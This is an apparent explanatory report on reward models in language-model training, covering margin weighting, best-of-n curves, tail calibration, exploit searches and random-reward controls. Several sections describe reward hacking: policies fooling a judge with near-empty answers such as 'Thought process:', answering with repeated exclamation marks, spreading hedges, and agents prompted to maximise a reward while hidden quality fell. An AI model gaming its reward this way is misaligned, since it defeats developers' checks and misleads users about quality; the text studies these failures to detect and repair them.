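Suppose a reward model adds four points to any answer containing the phrase "experts agree", and these answers are really one point worse than answers without it. When only one answer in a pair contains the phrase, that answer leads by three points. In all other pairs, the better answer is one point better and leads by one point. A mistake about the phrase then has three times the weight of a correct comparison.

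When 1% of answers contain the phrase, about 2% of pairs are mixed, so accuracy is 98% and the net push towards better answers is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.92 per pair. But RLOO also makes the phrase more common. Once it appears in about 15% of answers, a quarter of the pairs are mixed and the net push falls to zero. At 30%, accuracy is still 58%, but the net push is −0.68.

With equal weights, the net push would never become negative in this example. The phrase would still spread because it wins every mixed pair. Removing the margins therefore slows the exploitation of a flaw but does not correct it.

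### Teaching a reward model how far apart to put answers

If margins don't reflect the size of a difference by themselves, developers can try to build it in when they train the reward model. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. Its annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the loss became

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m),

with a larger m for stronger preferences. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when m is 0 and 0.69 when m is 1, so training widens the gap further for clear preferences than for slight ones.

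Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert's book, its benefit had diminished as the amount of data grew. Margins could still matter, since with enough comparisons a reward model may learn the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose between similar answers.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, object that Llama 2's term requires extra annotation, so they calculate m automatically. Their rule reverses Llama 2's by setting a larger m when the two answers are similar in meaning and the reward model scores them close together, so that training concentrates on hard pairs. They report higher accuracy on several benchmarks and better results in RLHF.

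Which rule is better depends on why the answers are similar. A larger target gap would help with the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat, which scored only 0.01 apart although one was wrong. But if two answers are similar because they are about equally good, the same target would train the reward model to exaggerate a trivial difference. Margins produced this way no longer indicate to RLOO which comparisons are doubtful.

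### Keeping only pairs with a large gap

DPO ignores the size of the gap, so developers who want to use that information often discard pairs with small gaps. Tsai and colleagues tested how much the cut-off matters in Direct Nash Optimization, which seeks a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any other policy and in practice applies DPO repeatedly. In each of three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five answers per prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated them and an answer of its own from 0 to 6. The researchers kept pairs whose ratings differed by at least a set threshold and trained the policy on them.

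| Minimum rating gap | Pairs kept | Average rating of rejected answers | Win rate against GPT-4o, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The strictest threshold discarded almost 99% of the pairs that the loosest one kept, but the trained models' win rates stayed within 2.4 points of one another. The untrained model's win rate was 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, and the standard error of an unadjusted win rate was up to 1.9 points, so the differences between thresholds could easily be noise.

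The clearest pairs may contain nearly all the useful information, or a small number of pairs of almost any kind might have achieved most of the gain. Training on 1,815 randomly chosen pairs would help to decide between these explanations. The sweep also has no run without a threshold, although Tsai and colleagues report that the method's creators had found filtering better than training on all pairs.

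As the rating gap grew, the rejected answers became much worse, while the preferred answers' average rating stayed between 5.8 and 6.0. With a gap of 5, the policy learns to prefer an excellent answer to a terrible one, which a decent policy may already do. Tsai and colleagues also warn that a large rating gap is not necessarily a large gap in the probability of winning, which is what the method's theory requires.

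### Should close pairs count for more or for less?

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, gives close pairs more weight. His reasoning is that a policy learns little from obvious comparisons and may become overconfident on them, while subtle ones have more to teach it. He trains a reward model on the human preferences and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

w = σ(c × h) / σ(h),

where h is the reward model's margin in favour of the answer that people preferred. The factor c is above 1 for small margins and below 1 for large ones. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy's implicit margin should end up at c × h instead of h.

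He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and a language model judged the summaries. The net win rate (wins minus losses) against ordinary DPO was 31% to 35% across several sampling temperatures. Most of the benefit came from amplifying small margins. With amplification alone, the policy's net win rate against the untrained model was 80% to 83%, compared with 48% to 52% for damping alone and 42% to 45% for ordinary DPO.

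Some of this gain may instead come from ignoring annotation errors, because the formula removes much of the influence of labels that the reward model disagrees with. When the reward model agrees with the human label, w lies between 0.5 and 2, so the amplification is modest. When it disagrees by a small margin, w can be tiny. With c = 4, a pair with h = 0.5 has a weight of 1.42, but a pair with h = −0.5 has 0.32 and one with h = −1 has 0.07. One could test this explanation by giving extra weight only to close pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label and leaving disputed pairs at 1.

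Rho sets w to 1 for disputed pairs with large margins, because the formula would otherwise give them enormous weights. To test this safeguard, he inverted the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large margins. Gradients stayed close to those of ordinary DPO, whereas without the safeguard they rose by orders of magnitude. The test shows that training on such data remains stable, but not that it produces good summaries.

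Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) favour the opposite rule in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. They regard small margins as a sign of ambiguous labels, so their method, γ-PO, gives more weight to clear pairs. It subtracts a target γ from the policy's implicit margin before calculating the loss, and it sets a higher target for pairs that the policy already separates widely, which strengthens their gradient. They report an average improvement of 4.4% over other methods on standard chat benchmarks with four base models.

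Khorasani and colleagues also give clear pairs a higher target, but they take the strength of the preference from annotators and add a learned scale q for each prompt. In the main version, the loss for each pair is

−log σ( (policy's implicit margin − τ × stated strength) / q ),

where τ is a constant. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the policy has reached the target. To estimate q, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each policy's margins on the remaining prompts are from their targets. A small network then predicts q from the prompt, within limits of 0.5 and 2.

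With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this version won 55.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. A version that also divided each answer's log-probability ratio by its length won 65.3%, but 56.6% when q was fixed at 1. The judge was a reward model, which might share biases with the training data. A second test used different prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge, and compared each model's answers with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-normalised version won 21.6% of these comparisons, or 17.8% with q fixed at 1, and ordinary DPO won 16.4%.

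The learned scale seems to help, but we can't tell whether it measures uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues prove that a single comparison between two different answers can't identify q for a prompt, and 97% of the HelpSteer3 prompts in their training data had only one distinct pair. The network can use information from similar prompts, but its estimates may also reflect other sources of error in the auxiliary policies. They also show that, in one idealised case, prompts with more variable answer lengths get a larger q even though nothing else differs.

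### Gaps between equally good answers

Weighting by the margin works less well when many answers are equally good, because most reward models still give them different scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. A leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8. RLOO would give the 18-point gap between the two correct answers a very large weight.

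They therefore measure two properties separately. *Discriminative ability* is essentially pairwise accuracy, and *specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, within some tolerance. A score can have perfect discriminative ability and very poor specificity. For example, suppose that quality comes in levels, and that the score rises by s from one level to the next but also contains an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The score then always ranks answers from different levels correctly, but it almost never gives two answers at the same level the same score.

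Small score gaps can add up to a large share of the training signal. In this model, the average gap is s/3 between two answers at the same level and s between two answers one level apart. On average, a comparison between equals therefore gets a third of the weight of a comparison between answers one level apart, consistent with the self-weighting argument. But if 90% of the policy's pairs are between equals and the other 10% are one level apart, comparisons between equals make up three-quarters of the total weight. Purely random errors in these comparisons would mostly cancel over many updates, but if the errors follow a pattern, such as a slight preference for cautious wording, the updates add up and the policy learns the pattern.

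Viswanathan and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on two kinds of preference pair. Most pairs rewarded following an instruction, and the rest rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" when both answers were equally correct. When 20% of the pairs rewarded hedging, policies trained with GRPO at first followed instructions better, then hedged increasingly often and became less accurate.

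Their remedy turns the score into ranks. They run the reward model four times on each answer, with a random 2% of its internal units switched off, and use the spread of the scores to estimate the uncertainty. They group answers whose scores are probably within a chosen distance of each other, and reward each answer with the rank of its group. This greatly reduced hedging in the 20% experiment, but it can also merge answers that really differ. On the Ties questions from RewardBench 2, it raised the specificity of the reward model GRM from 41% to 79% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%.

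Policies trained on ranks did better than policies trained on raw scores in 10 of 24 comparisons, which covered four public reward models, three benchmarks and two KL penalties. Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as unchanged because the difference was within one standard deviation over three runs. This threshold is loose. One result counted as unchanged even though average accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, because a single failed run made the standard deviation very large.

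All these runs used GRPO, which may explain part of the benefit of discretisation. GRPO rescales the score gaps within each prompt, so eight equally good answers with slightly different scores still produce a strong update. If discretisation puts all eight in the same group, they get the same reward and the prompt has no effect. Discretisation may thus restore some of the link between gap size and update size that GRPO removes. Repeating the experiment with RLOO, where small gaps already produce small updates, would show how much of the benefit remains.

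### Why opposite rules can both report gains

The methods define a margin differently, and they don't weight the same kind of pair.

| Method | Where the margin comes from | Treatment of close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's reward model | Strength stated by annotators | Smaller target gap |
| Li and colleagues | Similarity of the answers and the reward model's current gap | Larger target gap |
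| Rho | A reward model trained on the same preferences | More weight if the reward model agrees with the label |
| Sun and colleagues | The policy's implicit margin | Less weight |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Strength stated by annotators, with a scale for each prompt | Smaller target gap |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | The reward model's gap relative to its uncertainty | Same reward |

A small margin may mean that the answers are equally good, that the label is unreliable, or that the difference is real but hard to detect. Giving close pairs extra weight helps in the last case and does harm in the others, so the best rule depends on which kind of close pair is most common in the data. Rho used human comparisons of summaries, where a close pair may contain a subtle but real difference. Sun and colleagues had a reward model score five answers per prompt and kept only the best and the worst.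 If the scores are Gaussian, those two are on average twice as far apart as two answers picked at random, so the selection removed many close pairs.

The two rules are also less opposed than they sound, because both give less weight to some of the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Rho nearly removes close pairs where the reward model's ranking contradicts the label, and Sun and colleagues reduce the influence of pairs where the policy's ranking does.

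Results also depend heavily on tuning. Rho's strongest competitor was β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for each batch of pairs according to the policy's average margin. When Khorasani and colleagues ran β-DPO with their 8-billion-parameter model, it won only 8.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and wrote answers more than twice as long. γ-PO won 49.8%, which is no improvement, although it won 54.6% with a smaller model. These runs show that a gain in one setting is weak evidence of a gain in another. They don't refute the original results, because Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the competing methods, and the main results of Sun and colleagues come from adding γ-PO to a different method, SimPO.

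Any rule that changes the weights or targets also changes how far the policy moves at each step, which can matter more than the choice of pairs. Tsai and colleagues found that switching between two learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points, several times the effect of varying the rating gap across their whole range. Shuffling the weights at random among the pairs would be a useful control. The average weight would stay the same, so any advantage of the original rule over the shuffled one would come from the margins.

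## What can be learned before a full training run?

Developers can find many of a score's faults before paying for a full training run, regardless of how training uses the scores. Several cheaper tests apply part of the optimisation pressure that a full run would. The table orders these tests by how far the outputs they examine are from the starting policy.

| Test | Distance from the starting policy, in nats | What a bad result shows |
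|---|---|---|
| Label random pairs of the policy's own answers | 0 | The score can't rank this policy's answers |
| Label the four top-scoring answers out of 32 | About 2.1 | The score can't tell which of the favoured answers are good |
| Best-of-n up to n = 256 | Up to 4.5 | Selection stops helping, or does harm, from a known n |
| Search for bad outputs with high scores | No limit | Training would have something to exploit |

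A bad result at any step is a reason to stop and repair the score. A good result covers only the distance tested.

### Labelling the policy's best answers

Suppose developers draw 32 answers to each of 200 prompts from the policy they intend to train, and score them all. For each prompt, people who can't see the scores then grade the four highest-scoring answers and four others picked at random. These 1,600 grades are enough to compare within-prompt accuracy among the highest-scoring answers with accuracy on ordinary pairs. Without further labelling, the developers can also use the scored samples to calculate the reward variance and the average score used in harm-aware accuracy.

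Accuracy at the top will usually be lower, because the top answers have similar scores. In the Gaussian model, a score that ranks 75% of random pairs correctly ranks only about 62% of pairs correctly among the top four of 32 answers. A result near 62% therefore doesn't indicate a fault. A result clearly below 50% would mean that the score tends to rank worse answers above better ones among those that training will reinforce first. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on how correlated the errors are within each prompt. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing only average rewards can miss such faults.

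Graded outputs can also support a forecast. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate how much human-rated quality will rise when a policy moves a small KL divergence K towards higher scores:

gain ≈ A√K + B × K, where A = √2 × covariance(quality, score) / standard deviation(score).

B corrects for how quality behaves among outputs far from the average score, and a negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. The formula has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but Choi and colleagues calculate both constants from ratings, before any optimisation. With invented values of A = 0.5 and B = −0.4, the forecast gain at K = 0.10 is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 rating points.

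On human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, the two-term forecast had a lower error on held-out outputs than A√K alone. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is at 0.19. When they trained a policy with DPO, the actual gain was about half of what the idealised calculation gives at the same divergence. Their main experiments also pooled outputs from different prompts, so some of the forecast gain may come from favouring easy prompts, which training can't do.

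### The best-of-n curve

Plotting an independent measure of quality against n shows directly where selection by the score stops helping. For a curve with n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, developers can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 256 answers to each of 400 prompts from the starting policy, score them, and put each prompt's answers in random order.
2. Find the highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.
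3. Have people or automatic checks grade these winners in shuffled order. The grader must not be the reward model or a close relative of it.

When n increases fourfold, the previous winner remains the winner a quarter of the time, so each prompt needs four grades on average instead of five. If an automatic check can grade all 256 answers, it is better to average over every possible subset of size n. When the answers are ranked from lowest to highest score, the answer at rank j gets a weight of C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. At n = 256 only the top answer has any weight, so the curve is noisiest there.

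The table gives invented results for three scores.

| n | KL from start, in nats | Winners from the policy's top 1% by score | Score 1: correct | Score 2: correct | Score 3: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% | 67% | 63% | 68% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 72% | 64% | 74% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 75% | 64% | 68% |

Score 1 is still improving the answers at n = 256, so the test has found no fault in it.

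Score 2 reaches a plateau after n = 16, either because the samples contain few better answers or because the score can't pick them out. The share of prompts with at least one correct answer among the 256 samples shows which. If it is 95%, the score is the limiting factor and a better reward model would help. If it is only 65%, the policy is the limiting factor and the plateau is only weak evidence against the score.

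With score 3, the share of correct winners falls by 6 points between n = 64 and n = 256. Suppose the winner changed from right to wrong on 60 prompts and from wrong to right on 36. The 95% margin for the difference is then 4.8 points, so the fall is probably real. Treating the two figures as unrelated samples would widen the margin to 6.3 points, and the fall could be mistaken for noise. Choosing the highest point after seeing the curve exaggerates the drop that follows, so a borderline fall needs confirmation on fresh prompts. The fault lies mostly in the highest-scoring 1% of answers, which supply nearly all the winners at n = 256. The quickest way to identify it is to read the winning answers on the 60 prompts that went from right to wrong.

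Real curves vary a good deal. Yu and colleagues found the fall on GSM8K with a Llama policy. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH-500, and scored them with four reward models. None of the eight curves had a statistically reliable fall. The two studies used different policies and mostly different reward models, so a curve from another policy is a poor substitute for one measured on the policy to be trained.

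The input format also affects the result. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model only the MATH-500 answers, as if a user had written them, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. When they used the normal chat format with a placeholder for the question, accuracy fell only 0.8 points, and that drop was not reliable. Developers should therefore run the test in the exact format that training will use.

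### Tail calibration

*Tail calibration* is the relation between score and true quality among the highest-scoring outputs for a prompt. Gui and colleagues measure it with 32 graded answers per prompt:

E_tail = average over prompts of (mean quality of the top four answers by score − mean quality of all 32).

If half the answers to a prompt are correct, the prompt contributes +0.25 when three of the top four are correct and −0.25 when only one is. A negative average means the top eighth is worse than a random draw, and best-of-n at around n = 8 depends heavily on that part of the ranking. Like accuracy, the statistic depends only on the order of the scores.

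They calculated it for 13 reward models on five tasks from the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Six of the 65 combinations had a negative E_tail, all of them on Python programming problems. For Eurus-RM-7B, best-of-n performance peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. For three others, selection reduced performance from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three was Nemotron-340B, so large reward models can have this problem too.

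To test whether E_tail could predict when a limit on n would help, they calculated it on half of the prompts. If it was negative, they chose a maximum n on that half and measured the benefit on the other half. E_tail had an AUROC of 0.983 for identifying the cases in which a limit helped. Ordinary accuracy on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. The reward models with bad tails on the programming problems tended to rank answers to those problems poorly in general. For example, Starling-RM-7B ranked only 38.7% of pairs correctly.

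Tail calibration therefore didn't prove better than accuracy at detecting trouble, although it does indicate which values of n are at risk. Its advantage might be clearer when scores are accurate. In one simulation where errors were largest among bad outputs, best-of-n still peaked at n = 32 and then declined, even though the score had 82.8% accuracy. None of the real reward models showed this pattern.

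E_tail also depends on the policy. Eurus had an E_tail of +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Sampling 32 answers per prompt also cannot reveal a fault in the top thousandth of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve measured only up to some n cannot rule out a decline at larger n. They did not train any policies.

### Does the curve predict the result of policy gradient?

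Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced the best-of-n curve to a single number. They fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to the proxy reward and to true quality, and defined the degree of over-optimisation as

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the curve for true quality).

A γ near zero means true quality keeps up with the proxy. Across 14 public reward models, tested on 500 maths problems with n up to 1,024 and two policies, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results, whereas existing benchmarks explained little. This is encouraging evidence that results from best-of-n tests carry over to policy-gradient training, though only for maths problems with checkable answers.

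Measuring γ took over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues compared how well 16 benchmark designs that need fewer scored answers predicted it. With one of the policies, pairing a human-written solution with a wrong one from a GPT-4 model without RLHF, as RewardBench does, explained only 3% of the variation in γ. Comparing one correct machine-written solution with nine wrong ones from various models explained 94%. The wrong solutions in the first design tended to be much longer than the correct ones, so a reward model's bias toward longer or shorter answers could affect its score.

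The paper warns against choosing whichever benchmark predicts γ best. One design that correlated at close to 0.9 with γ explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. With 14 reward models, that difference could easily be noise. The warning is still sensible, because γ is measured with best-of-n sampling, which can only select from the starting policy's outputs.

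Suppose a strange answer depends on 20 choices of wording, each with a probability of 10%. The policy gives the whole answer about once in 10^20 attempts, so no practical best-of-n test will find it. But if each choice raises the score a little, policy-gradient training can reinforce each one separately. Once each has a probability of 90%, the policy gives the whole answer 12% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is then about 35 nats, and best-of-n would need roughly 5 × 10^15 samples to reach the same divergence.

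*You Only Judge Once* (2026) tested reward models for systems that answer questions about images and video. It evaluated them by pairwise accuracy and best-of-n, and used some for training with GRPO. Two of the four training configurations with rewards for single responses led to reward hacking. In one, the policy answered every input with repeated exclamation marks. In the other, the policy's hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A normal policy almost never answers with a row of exclamation marks, so sampling from it would be unlikely to reveal that the reward model scores such answers highly.

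### Searching for bad outputs with high scores

Since sampling can't reach such outputs, developers have to look for them deliberately. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example found by accident while training a policy with a language model as judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The training collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept approving them.

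They then gave ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of reasoning questions. The table compares how often the judges approved these responses with how accurately they graded ordinary answers on the VerifyBench benchmark.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Near-empty responses approved, on average | Highest approval rate for one response on one dataset |
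|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The six judges are within 1.5 points of one another on accuracy, but their average approval rates for near-empty responses range from 0.1% to 66.8%. An ordinary test set contains few such responses, so approving them barely lowers a judge's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge in the run that collapsed.

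The last row shows the model that Zhao and colleagues trained to fix the problem. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 judged answers, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to the set and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, so the model did not improve by memorising them. Multi-sub RM was fine-tuned from the same base model on the original 160,000 examples, without the fragments. Ordinary fine-tuning as a judge therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over the general-purpose models, and adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors.

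Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average approval rate of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge cut its approval rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions.

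However, a fixed list of ten responses is a weak test, because a policy training against the repaired judge could discover other responses that fool it. Zhao and colleagues also leave tricks at the end of an answer, such as a show of checking one's work, to later research.

Developers can also have a capable policy do the searching by telling it to maximise the reward. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents that build predictive models from tables of data. The reward was a fixed formula, not a learned score, and combined predictive performance (55%), coverage of the planned steps (15%) and checks on the code (30%), minus penalties. Two prompts that told agents to maximise the reward raised it by 0.003 and 0.014, but quality on hidden test data fell by 0.050 and 0.039, on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a reference model.

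The reward rose while the hidden quality fell, but the gains in reward are so small that the agents probably did not find a powerful exploit. The instruction may just have distracted them. In a stricter test with 120 adversarial attempts, Tsymbalov and colleagues found that the reward fell by 0.027 and quality by 0.083. This failure to exploit the reward is only weakly reassuring, because an agent gets many thousands of attempts in training but only a few when prompted.

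Developers can test a learned score on near-empty answers, padded answers and good answers with one fact changed. They can also ask a strong model to write bad answers that score well, showing it the scores after each round. They should then compare each bad answer's score with the scores of the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If the bad answer scores below their average, training will tend to discourage it. If it scores above the best of them, the score has a fault that the policy could learn to exploit, and developers urgently need to check whether the policy already writes milder versions of that answer. After fixing the score, they can test it on exploits kept out of the new training data to see whether the fix generalises.

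The strongest way to search for exploits before a full run is a brief training run on a small set of prompts, with no KL penalty. People read the exploits it produces, and the developers then discard the policy. Answer length and KL divergence are worth logging throughout, because in the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, answers shortened abruptly as the divergence surged.

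## How can an improvement after training be attributed to the score?

Developers usually compare the trained policy with the starting one. If the trained policy does better, training helped, but the information in the score may not have been the reason. The score's contribution is the difference in performance between the trained policy and the one that the same training would have produced with an uninformative reward. A single run can't produce both policies, so developers need a causal experiment with control runs (called arms) that differ only in the reward.

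### Gains that need no information about quality

A trained policy can appear to have improved only because it was given more attempts than the starting policy. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and training doesn't change that. If the starting policy gets one attempt while the trained policy gets four and succeeds when any of them is right, the measured success rate still rises from 50% to 94%.

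Policies can also improve on a benchmark by learning its answer format. Many maths benchmarks count an answer only if it appears inside a marked box. A model that often solves the problem but omits the box will get higher accuracy as soon as training makes boxes more common.

A third source is sharpening, in which training makes a policy's most common answers more common. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. If it learns to always give its most common answer, its accuracy on that problem rises from 40% to 100%, although nothing in training indicated which answer was right. On problems where the most common answer is wrong, the same change lowers accuracy to zero, so the overall effect depends on the starting policy.

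### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* how large such gains can be. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba, with rewards of 0 or 1, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The starting model solved 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned a point in training | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
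| Answer key | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A wrong answer that had won the majority vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

If the random reward is the control, information about correctness accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with the answer key. The incorrect labels are a less suitable control because they carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, and that a response can match a label only if it contains a readable answer.

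Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly gained little from the spurious rewards or got worse. Even the Qwen maths model gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended. The weak and spurious rewards changed its accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewards based on the answer key did clearly better.

The gain from random rewards is puzzling because each answer's expected advantage is then zero, so training should raise its probability as often as lower it. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, a rule that stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. A token at 50% can then rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, and one that starts above 83% can never reach the limit. Clipping can therefore favour what the model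 already tends to do.

One such habit was writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The starting model did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. After training on random rewards, about 95% of its answers contained code. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. But results without clipping varied a lot between random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run), and some runs still reached high accuracy by chance. A single run would therefore not have been enough to tell whether random rewards help without clipping.

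### Do the gains come from clipping, memory or a weak baseline?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the random-reward gain but attributed it to contamination, the presence of test problems in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any problem. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewards for correct answers produced steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

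The completion test is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive because long calculations are not only newer to the model than competition problems but also a different kind of task, so a habit that helps with geometry may not help with a ten-step sum. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers, but it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also include questions the model had learned to answer in some other way.

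*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both explanations. It derives limits on the bias from clipping and concludes that the bias is too small to teach the model anything useful, although clipping does make outputs less varied. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's maths models can't explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model that almost never wrote code, though on only two tasks. Code reasoning is therefore one habit that training can amplify, but it doesn't explain every gain from spurious rewards.

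The baseline may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the maths model up to its accuracy without the template. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, which is higher than the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who question the baselines in several such papers, argue that training should at least beat this kind of prompting before anyone claims that it improved reasoning.

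In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the cause of the random-reward gains unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Shao and colleagues gave clipping a more central place in their February 2026 revision. Whatever the cause, a reward with no information can produce a large gain on some policies, so an experiment needs its own random-reward arm. These studies used automatic rewards, but the same problem arises when the reward is a learned score.

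### A design with five arms

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) included such controls when they tested a new learned score in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The score comes from a judge model with about 27 billion parameters, which is given a problem and an answer, but not the answer key, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They asked each question with the two options in both orders, averaged the results, and adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The judge comes from their own company, FuturixAI.

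They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Every trained arm used the same problems, 100 steps and the same learning rate, and only the reward changed:

- the new judge's probability;
- the answer key;
- a simpler judge, which used the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration procedure but read its ordinary next-word probabilities;
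- a coin toss;
- no training.

They checked the final answers against reference solutions, with four attempts per problem on MATH-500.

| Reward | Accuracy after 50 steps | Accuracy after 100 steps | Mean answer length after 100 steps, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.8% | 863 |
| Simpler judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | 856 |
| New judge | 73.9% | 76.8% | 1,056 |
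| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The new judge's arm gained 4.65 points over no training and 4.0 points (95% interval 2.05 to 6.05) over the random arm. Random reward helped far less here than in the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, possibly because Qwen3-1.7B had already gone through post-training. Shao and colleagues found that models with earlier reinforcement learning improved little under almost any reward.

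The random arm also helps to interpret smaller findings. After training on the new judge, the policy solved 31 problems that the starting policy had failed in all four attempts, and it lost 15 that the starting policy had solved. The random arm gained 25 such problems and lost 22. Much of this turnover is therefore chance, so the 31 newly solved problems are not by themselves good evidence of new abilities. The net gains, 16 for the new judge and 3 for the random arm, are more informative.

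Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each arm with one seed, so their intervals cover variation between problems but not between training runs. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of one point (an invented but plausible value), the interval for the gain over random would widen to about 0.6 to 7.4 points. The evidence that the new judge's information helped would still be fairly good, but much weaker than the published p-value of 0.0001 suggests.

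### A better judge without a detectably better policy

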